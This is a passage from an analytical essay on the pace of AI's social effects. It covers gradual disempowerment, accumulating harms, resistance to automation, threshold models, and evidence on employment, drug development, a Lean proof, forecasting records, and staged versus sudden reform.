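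AI reduces the need for people's labour and thinking, which weakens both kinds of influence. A consumer without income, for example, can't reward good companies. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Losses of influence in one area also spread to others, because companies can turn profits into political influence and use that influence to make more profit. If this continues far enough, people can no longer obtain resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case they can't secure the means to live.

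Competition can cause this change without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Expectations can also speed up the change. Fewer people will train for a profession they expect AI to take over, so employers will have fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

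The best historical evidence concerns states. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European governments became more responsive partly because they depended on their people for taxes and military service. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to give them less say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labor.

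Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies may fail. Like Laine, they doubt that a guaranteed income would restore people's influence. Such an income would also move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Protest is the traditional last resort, but AI surveillance could help governments stop it early.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, and people might be richer than ever under it. They compare human culture under AI to Indigenous cultures in North America today, many of which produce remarkable art with modern tools but have little influence over the states they live in. Rising incomes would be poor evidence that all was well, so they suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that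 AI makes, the share of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these would be hard to measure. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends would still be recorded as making the decision, and laws were complex long before AI, so their complexity may not reflect its influence.

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to contrast their hypothesis with an abrupt AI takeover, but they set no timetable, so the change could still be fast. They also ask whether there are tipping points beyond which people couldn't recover their influence. If there are, one moment in a gradual process could matter far more than the years before and after it.

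### Accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a superintelligent system taking control, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed.

Her main example is an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks of household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. People who can't agree on what is true, for example, will struggle to respond to an attack on the power grid.

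Kasirzadeh borrows the reasoning from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. When one power station fails, others take on its load and may fail in turn. The same small fault can be harmless if the grid has spare capacity and disastrous if it doesn't. In her account, spare capacity is lost slowly before a sudden collapse.

The institutions she describes stop working, whereas those Kulveit and colleagues describe may work very efficiently for someone or something other than the public. A society could therefore avoid one outcome and suffer the other. For example, a government that used AI to prevent every riot and blackout would look resilient, but its citizens might have no influence.

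The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse could happen, not that one is likely. Engineers also add capacity to power grids after a failure. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility increases overall, and that assumption needs evidence. Researchers could look for it by recording how long institutions take to recover from successive shocks of similar size.

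### Resistance and the "social singularity"

The point about the missing engineers is close to Petr Jedlička's main objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in scenarios where people mostly watch as their society slides towards disaster. He thinks real people would notice and organise, and that the resulting conflict would send different countries in different directions.

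English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, but this may understate what the farm labourers achieved. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, judged their revolt the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, in which the union demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation.

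He expects opposition from both sides. People whose jobs or investments depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who lose work or independence could form a resistance. Personal relationships may deepen the split. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, and others will resent systems that seem to tell them how to live.

Countries will also diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union has stricter AI law and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can control both deployment and public discussion, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A single political event can set a country's course for a long time. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same width spread across the United States.

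Jedlička's most original idea is that a social singularity could come before the technological one, the reverse of the order people usually imagine. If enough people believe the technological singularity is near, their actions could transform society before any machine reaches it. In a bank run, similarly, depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Belief in a coming singularity might also prevent one, if alarmed governments restricted AI development.

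A person close to DOGE dismissed worries about losing government experts on the grounds that AGI was about to replace them. This is a small example of acting on an expectation, but it falls well short of a social singularity. Jedlička reserves that term for responses powerful enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, and he gives no measure of how powerful that is. Without one, people could apply the term after the fact to almost any large political change involving AI.

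His criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair. They do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that resistance would become harder as AI spread. The screenwriters' strike doesn't refute this, because studios still needed writers. Withholding labour works best before AI can do the work, and the same strike ten years later might achieve nothing. Both accounts can therefore be right, but about different periods. Conflict is likely to change the outcome while people still have something to withhold, so early resistance matters more than its size suggests.

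### How slow causes produce sudden effects

Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter on why such conflicts are hard to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter studied choices, such as joining a strike or a riot, that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows,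 because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

Granovetter's general rule is that

share acting in the next round = share of people whose threshold is at or below the share acting now

The process stops when the two shares are equal. Under this rule, a steady cause can also have a sudden effect. In an invented example, employers decide whether to hand a certain kind of work to AI. In the first year, the average employer will do so once 25% of its rivals have. These thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. As the software improves, the average threshold falls by one percentage point a year.

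| Year | Average threshold | Share of employers using AI for the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 22% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 21% | nearly 100% |

The software improved no faster in the fifth year than in the second. In the first four years, the switching stopped after a few employers. In the fifth, each small group that switched was just large enough to persuade the next group to follow. An observer in year four could reasonably have predicted 4% or 5% for the following year.

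In the model, people can join without delay, which fits riots better than companies. If each employer needed two years to reorganise, the last jump would take many years, because employers would react to one another in sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks would then slow a sudden change. The example is most realistic where switching is easy and falling behind is damaging.

Small accidents matter greatly in Granovetter's model. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, just over half of them will produce no rioters or only one, even though a perfectly representative crowd would all riot. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories. But people don't always follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds some random behaviour to the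 model and shows that it can start a cascade that would otherwise never begin. In large groups, this randomness makes the outcome depend more on how strongly people want the change, and so makes it more predictable. A whole country's response to AI is therefore unlikely to depend on one missing person, although a single company's or town's might.

Predicting a cascade requires knowing people's thresholds, which they may have good reason to conceal. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. Each person who keeps quiet makes the government look more popular, which gives others a reason to keep quiet too. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then lead some people to speak out, which encourages others to do the same. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha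 Mounk that people don't like hiding their views and suffer for it, so many are ready to stop once it seems safe.

This explains why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. A future protester knows she is angry, but she and her neighbours see only each other's obedience. Nobody, including the secret police, knows enough to predict what they will all do.

The theory applies only partly to AI. In democracies, people freely tell pollsters that AI worries them, so there is less hidden opinion to reveal. Citizens of authoritarian states and employees whose managers are enthusiastic about AI have more reason to stay quiet. Polls also measure opinions rather than thresholds. Someone may dislike AI for years without acting on it, and a survey won't show how many others would have to join a strike before that person did.

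### Where the views conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once each view has its own subject.

| View | Main subject | Expected pace | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Capability and research | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | Ten years after powerful AI arrives, new treatments still appear at about the old rate |
| Bottlenecks | Adoption | Decades | Hospitals and other heavily regulated organisations reorganise around AI within a few years |
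| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions | Step by step, with no timetable | Citizens keep or gain influence over governments that no longer need their work or taxes |
| Accumulating harms | Resilience | Slow weakening, then collapse | Institutions recover more quickly from each new shock |
| Branching | Politics | Irregular and different in each country | AI puts many people out of work, little organised resistance follows, and countries change in much the same way |

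On present evidence, AI is more likely to change society suddenly in some ways and gradually in others than to change everything at the same pace. For example, AI could become far more capable within five years while most organisations take twenty to adapt. During those twenty years, people could slowly lose influence, and at some point a revolt could change the course of events. AI capabilities have already advanced much faster than the law, and the bottleneck argument does not rule out sudden political change.

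Amodei expects AI to help remove the obstacles to its own use, while Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace. In drug development, the time from a promising candidate to a treated patient is better evidence on this question than the number of new candidates, which both sides expect to rise. If that time falls quickly once capable AI is available, Amodei's view gains support, especially if AI simulations have replaced some of the tests. If it falls simply because regulators decided to accept more risk, human institutions would be responsible for the change.

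Branching is the hardest view to test. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue", so a quiet decade wouldn't refute his view. He could make it testable by naming a level of job loss and a period within which he would expect organised resistance. Gradual disempowerment has a similar weakness, because its supporters can interpret prosperity and calm as signs that people are losing influence comfortably.

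The bottleneck and disempowerment views make opposite predictions about human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with more and more of their work consisting of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect supervision to become a formality because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Utah's acne pilot could provide a little evidence about which prediction is right. Once physicians review only a weekly sample of prescriptions, the state could add some known errors to the sample, count how many the physicians catch, and check whether the software changes as a result.

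## How well have earlier patterns predicted AI's effects so far?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so we can now check predictions based on earlier technologies against four years of evidence. Some have done well, others badly, and a few were right about one part of AI's effects but wrong about another.

| Inherited prediction | Where it came from | What has happened so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
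| New technologies take decades to reach most people | Electricity | Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years | Wrong |
| Reorganising work takes much longer than getting the technology | Electricity and computers | Most organisations use AI, but few use AI agents | Right so far |
| Machines don't cause mass unemployment | Two centuries of industrialisation | American employment has kept growing | Right so far |
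| Particular groups lose before the average moves | Handloom weavers | Young Americans in exposed jobs have fallen behind | Probably right, but the cause is disputed |
| Pay falls before the number of workers does | Handloom weavers | Employment fell and base pay did not | Wrong |
| Testing and approval set the pace | Medicines | A drug found with AI still faces years of trials | Right for medicines, wrong for mathematics |
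| Famous mathematical problems stay open for decades | History of mathematics | AI solved two of the most famous within three months | Badly wrong |

### Electric motors and the J-curve

The first two predictions draw heavily on a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

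A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. The machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and a broken shaft still stopped everything connected to it. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But an old factory that still made money was rarely worth tearing down, so most of this rebuilding waited. David linked the rebuilding to about half of the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

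David wanted to explain a puzzle about computers that the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987, when he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described the pattern more exactly as the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology spends heavily on training and redesign, which statisticians mostly don't count as output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output drops to 90, and productivity seems to fall by 10%, although the ten workers are making something valuable. When they return a year later, the firm makes 115 units. Productivity now seems to jump by 28%, which overstates the improvement because nobody counted the redesign as an investment.

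Flat productivity is equally consistent with the J-curve, in which firms are making hidden investments that will raise productivity later, and with the technology not being much use to them. We can only tell which is happening by looking for the hidden investments themselves.

### Using AI and reorganising work

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (April 2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Electric motors spread through factories far more slowly, but the comparison is a little unfair because a factory motor ran all day, while a person can count as an AI user after trying a free chatbot. Adoption varies by country, from 64% in the United Arab Emirates to 28.3% in the United States.

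The gap between access and use is wider in organisations. Stanford HAI found that 88% of organisations had adopted AI in some form, but the share using AI agents was below 10% in nearly every business function. That share has probably risen since, as agents have improved a lot this year. Studies of particular tasks found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects in work that needs more judgement.

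Gains like these can barely show up in national figures, as happened with cotton, especially if workers spend the saved time on something less valuable. A 2026 survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was widespread but firms saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

The best evidence of hidden investment comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could strongly affect, such as accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and offered training, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily.

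Some people also had new work. About 8% of chatbot users at workplaces without active programmes had taken on new tasks, compared with about 17% at workplaces with them. About a quarter of these tasks involved fitting AI into existing work, such as writing a policy on its use, and another 35% involved checking its output or whether it complied with the rules. Teachers who had never used a chatbot reported spending time detecting homework that students had written with one.

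This is the kind of spending that the J-curve requires, so it supports the theory, but it doesn't show how large the eventual gain will be. Unlike redesigning a factory, checking AI's output may be a permanent expense. The comparison with electricity is therefore useful for predicting the order of events, with access first and reorganisation later, but not for predicting their dates.

### Young workers in the United States

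Two centuries of industrialisation suggest that new machines hurt particular groups without leaving most people unemployed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, have the most detailed American evidence on whether AI is following that pattern. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compare employment by age.

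Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

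The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 19%, because they came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, and the 19% is a simple comparison without that adjustment. On the simple measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the following year.

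Employment of young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left their jobs also fell, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Employment declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

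They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their results are reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already moving apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The most serious problem is that education may explain much of the gap. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

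This could mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second reading. Interest rates are a weaker rival explanation. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists argued that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much in exposed jobs, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

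The handloom weavers' pay collapsed years before their numbers did, but in the American data, hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has fallen while base pay has held up. The difference is probably due to how people were employed. Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece, so they could offer less for each one. A modern firm rarely cuts current employees' salaries, but it can easily leave a vacancy unfilled. Anyone who took the weavers' history as a guide and watched wages for the first sign of trouble would have missed the fall in hiring.

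### Why Denmark looks different

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish records of earnings, hours and employment up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release, rather than comparing exposed occupations with others. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT's release. After allowing for this, the economists found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. (According to FlowingData (2025), the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had ruled out effects above 1%.) Even daily users and people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day had gained nothing in pay.

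Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. But too few chatbot users moved to affect average earnings.

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark as well as in the United States, so the evidence doesn't show that AI is costing young Americans jobs while leaving Danes unaffected. In Denmark, the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

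The two methods can produce different results. Suppose every firm in an occupation hires 10% fewer young people, whether or not it uses AI. The American method shows a 10% decline relative to other occupations, while the Danish method shows no effect, because users and non-users changed by the same amount. The firms might all be cutting back because of an industry slump unrelated to AI, or because they expect AI to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero.

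They think any such hidden effect is small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. That is good evidence against a general decline, but weaker evidence against a decline among young people, who make up a small part of the total.

Timing also explains some of the difference, since the American data end 18 months later and AI improved enormously in that time. But it can't explain all of it, because if the American gap grew at a steady rate, it would already have been around 12% when the Danish data ended. Both studies support the prediction that employment as a whole would hold up. The Danish results are also a strong reason to doubt that firms' actual use of chatbots caused the early part of the decline in young workers' employment. They provide little evidence about 2025 and 2026, when firms could hand whole tasks to agents.

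### A drug trial and a proof

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is the last and usually the largest stage of testing before a company asks for approval. In the announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well.

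Insilico has said that it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, which is fast. But the project started around 2019, so even with a smooth path to approval, the whole process would take about a decade. AI shortened the search, but the drug still has to go through the same trials and approval process as any other. This is what the bottleneck view predicts. One drug is weak evidence, though, and the AI that found it was much less capable than today's, so we can't infer from this case how much newer systems might shorten the trials themselves.

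Mathematics has gone very differently. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, bears on how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed it the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's own timeline, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), lists a related result on 6 October and a proof of a more general version on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

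Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician, had meanwhile written a manuscript of more than 900 pages on the same problem without AI. He had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when Alpöge's proof appeared. Until recently, mathematicians had to check every long proof this way, which could take years. With Lean, a computer can do the checking, which removes this slow step.

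Other steps are still slow. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't award its million-dollar Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis until at least two years after publication. Mathematicians also want to understand why the result is true, and the explanation doesn't help much yet because it runs to more than 250,000 pages, by Häggström's count in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). Still, anyone can use the theorem before the prize is awarded. Patients don't have the same freedom to take rentosertib, because doctors can't legally prescribe it and nobody yet knows whether it is safe and effective enough.

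"Institutions set the pace" is therefore too broad a lesson to take from the past. They set it when people have to wait to find out whether something works, or when the law makes them wait anyway. Unlike the proof, the drug faces both delays, so if a legislature abolished drug approval, people would still have to wait to find out whether the drug works.

### What the forecasters got wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people gave probabilities for future events, using the same historical evidence available to everyone else. They included experts in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", who had unusually accurate records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers became known.

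Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across four questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

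The institute's later panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also underestimated AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2027. Many of those with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Some added that the two-year wait for the prize made an early date nearly impossible, but that wait applies only to the prize money, not to solving the problem. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, Williams reports, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved within weeks.

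One in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so a single such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But these errors were mostly in the same direction, with forecasters underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by December, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median answers were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

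Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best result was 81%.

Forecasts of social effects are much harder to score, because most concern 2027, 2030 or 2040. LEAP's experts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for only 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 5% in 2030, which fits rentosertib's schedule. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Neither happened in the first year, but his forecast runs until 2030. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity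 growth over a decade, a period that ends even later.

Errors about carbon capture suggest that people overestimate how fast large machines can be built and paid for, and AI's physical effects may also arrive later than expected. But carbon capture isn't a social effect of AI, so there is proof for only the first half of the claim that experts underestimate how fast AI's capabilities will improve and overestimate how fast society will change. One professional superforecaster has built the distinction between capabilities and social effects into his method. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he compares AI's abilities to a battery that is charging quickly and will discharge more slowly. Driverless cars, for example, have to win permission in one city after another.

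### What four years can't test

The earlier claims that have held up best rest on mechanisms that still operate. For example, lung disease takes as long to progress as it did before AI, and firms still find it easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them. Claims that gave only a rate or a date held up worst, whether they were about how fast machines spread or how often someone solves a famous problem. This broadly fits the ranking of knowledge by durability, in which numbers go out of date first.

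The 2022 tournament complicates that conclusion, because two crude rules beat the individual forecasters. One predicted no change and the other extended the current trend. Neither rule involved any understanding of causes, and neither can predict a break from past patterns. They did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. On the AI questions, trends were more useful than the reasons people gave for expecting those trends to stop.

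None of this shows which patterns would still hold near AGI, because every test so far happened while people were still needed. Even on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the line of attack before, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Four years of steady employment may be like Haavelmo's tests of a car on a flat road, whose results might not hold under other conditions. A good forecasting record on short-term questions doesn't help much either, because the forecasters who did best on them in the 2022 tournament shared no particular view of the long-term risks.

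A fall in employment among experienced workers may be the earliest sign that AI's effects are departing from earlier patterns. In the two groups of American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 has grown by about 10% since ChatGPT's release. If that is because experienced people are still needed to direct and check AI, their employment should start to weaken once they no longer are. The reassuring average for the whole workforce would then be much more likely to fall.

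## Is it better to replace an old order at once or in stages?

If employers did stop needing experienced workers, governments would have to decide how quickly to change rules written for an economy of human labour. Some changes have to happen all at once. Early on 3 September 1967, all drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right, because moving some vehicles before others would have caused fatal collisions. Most social arrangements don't require everyone to switch at the same moment, so reformers usually have a choice, and people have argued about which approach is better since at least the French Revolution.

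### Burke and Popper

Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, published *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in 1790, before the Terror began. He thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". An old institution has usually adapted to problems that people have since forgotten, so nobody can list everything it does. Reformers who abolish it discover some of its functions only when things go wrong, perhaps years later. Burke still thought some change was necessary, and wrote that a state "without the means of some change is without the means of its conservation".

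An institution's survival shows that it served somebody, but not necessarily everyone. Slavery, for example, lasted for millennia. The lessons built into an institution also come only from conditions it has operated under. Medical licensing reflects long experience of how human doctors fail, through poor training, drink or fraud, but no experience of software that could make the same mistake in a thousand clinics on the same morning.

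The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), but he assumed only that reformers make mistakes, not that old institutions are wise. A government that gets bad results after changing one thing has a fair idea of the cause, which it wouldn't have after changing twenty. Popper added that rulers committed to a sweeping plan tend to silence complaints, and so lose the information they need to correct it. He therefore recommended "piecemeal social engineering", changing one institution at a time and looking for unwanted effects.

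Small trials can mislead too. People may not adjust to a change they expect to end, and a reform tried alone may fail because it depends on other reforms. Popper's method works best where the parts of a society are fairly separable.

### The option of turning back

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) turns part of this argument into a model of Eastern Europe's move to markets. In the model, a government chooses the speed and order of its reforms, and nobody knows beforehand whether they will work.

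Some invented numbers show the main idea. A reform has two parts and a 40% chance of success. Success is worth 100 to the country. If the reform fails, undoing both parts costs 80. Doing everything at once is worth

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8

so voters should refuse. Now suppose the first part alone reveals whether the whole reform will work. Undoing that part costs only 30, and the delay reduces the gain from success to 90. Reform in stages is worth

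0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 30 = 18

and voters should accept. The option of turning back has made an unacceptable reform acceptable, although its chance of success is the same.

The result depends on the country learning something from the first stage. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble after a delay, and staging is worth 0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 80 = −12, which is worse than acting at once. Staging also loses its advantage if the first stage is as hard to undo as the whole change.

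Dewatripont and Roland also advise governments to begin with reforms that create supporters for the next ones. According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, advocates of speed also want to make reform permanent, but they hope to leave the next government with too much to reverse. This is risky when a reform might turn out badly. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* simulates growth in post-communist countries under both strategies and finds that even a fairly small chance of reversal favours reforming in stages.

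A government can also use stages against the public. An earlier paper, *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991), describes a government that controls the agenda and wins majority votes for plans that hurt the majority over time. It wins these votes by threatening to build its next majority from different people. A group of workers may accept a modest loss now because they fear that, if they refuse, the government will ally with everyone else against them next time. The government could not make this threat if there were a single vote on the whole plan.

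### China's two tracks

Even a good reform usually has losers, and they may block it. From the early 1980s, China partly avoided this problem by keeping its planned economy and letting a market grow beside it. *Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) explains how such a system can make an economy efficient without making anyone worse off.

In an invented example, a state plan requires a steel mill to sell 100 tonnes a year to a state factory at 50 yuan a tonne. The factory makes goods worth 150 yuan from each of the first 80 tonnes, but only 60 yuan from each of the last 20. The mill could produce 20 more tonnes at a cost of 70 yuan each. New private firms want 40 tonnes, each worth 110 yuan to them, and the market price would be 100 yuan.

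If the government abolishes the plan overnight, the state factory buys only 80 tonnes and pays twice as much for each. Under a dual-track system, the factory still receives its 100 tonnes at 50 yuan each. It may resell what it doesn't need, and the mill may sell its extra output at the market price.

| Yearly gain or loss (yuan) | Abolish the plan at once | Keep the plan and add a market |
|---|---|---|
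| Steel mill | +5,600 | +600 |
| State factory | −4,200 | +800 |
| New private firms | +400 | +400 |
| Total | +1,800 | +1,800 |

The total gain is the same because the steel ends up in the same places. In both cases, anyone deciding whether to make or use one more tonne faces the market price of 100. The old quota only determines who receives the money, so it works like a fixed yearly payment from the mill to the factory.

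Chinese agriculture followed roughly this pattern. Between 1978 and 1988, state grain purchases under the plan stayed near 50 million tonnes, while the harvest grew from about 305 to 394 million tonnes. The plan became less important without anyone abolishing it. This is a case of layering in which the new layer outgrew the old one.

For the system to work, the original plan must be feasible and the state must keep enforcing it, according to a companion paper, *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*. The mill earns 50 yuan more on every tonne it diverts from the factory to the market, so it will cheat if it can. The state must also not raise the quota when output grows, or the mill will have no reason to produce more. *Dual Track Reforms*, by Che and Facchini, adds that the method remains attractive only if the government controlled both prices and quantities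 to begin with. Where its control was incomplete, people can profit by shifting trades from one period to another, and some may end up worse off.

A reform "without losers" can still be unfair. Bramall points out in *Chinese Transition Paths* that the gap between the two prices created a class of people who bought cheaply from the state and sold at much higher market prices. He traces much of China's present inequality of wealth to this. In the invented example, the factory makes 1,000 yuan by reselling 20 tonnes of steel. If an official takes that steel and sells it privately, the official keeps the profit and the factory loses its compensation. Profiteering of this kind was one of the grievances behind the 1989 protests. The arrangement also postponed some losses until the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Chinese state firms laid off tens of millions of workers.

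### How partial reform goes wrong

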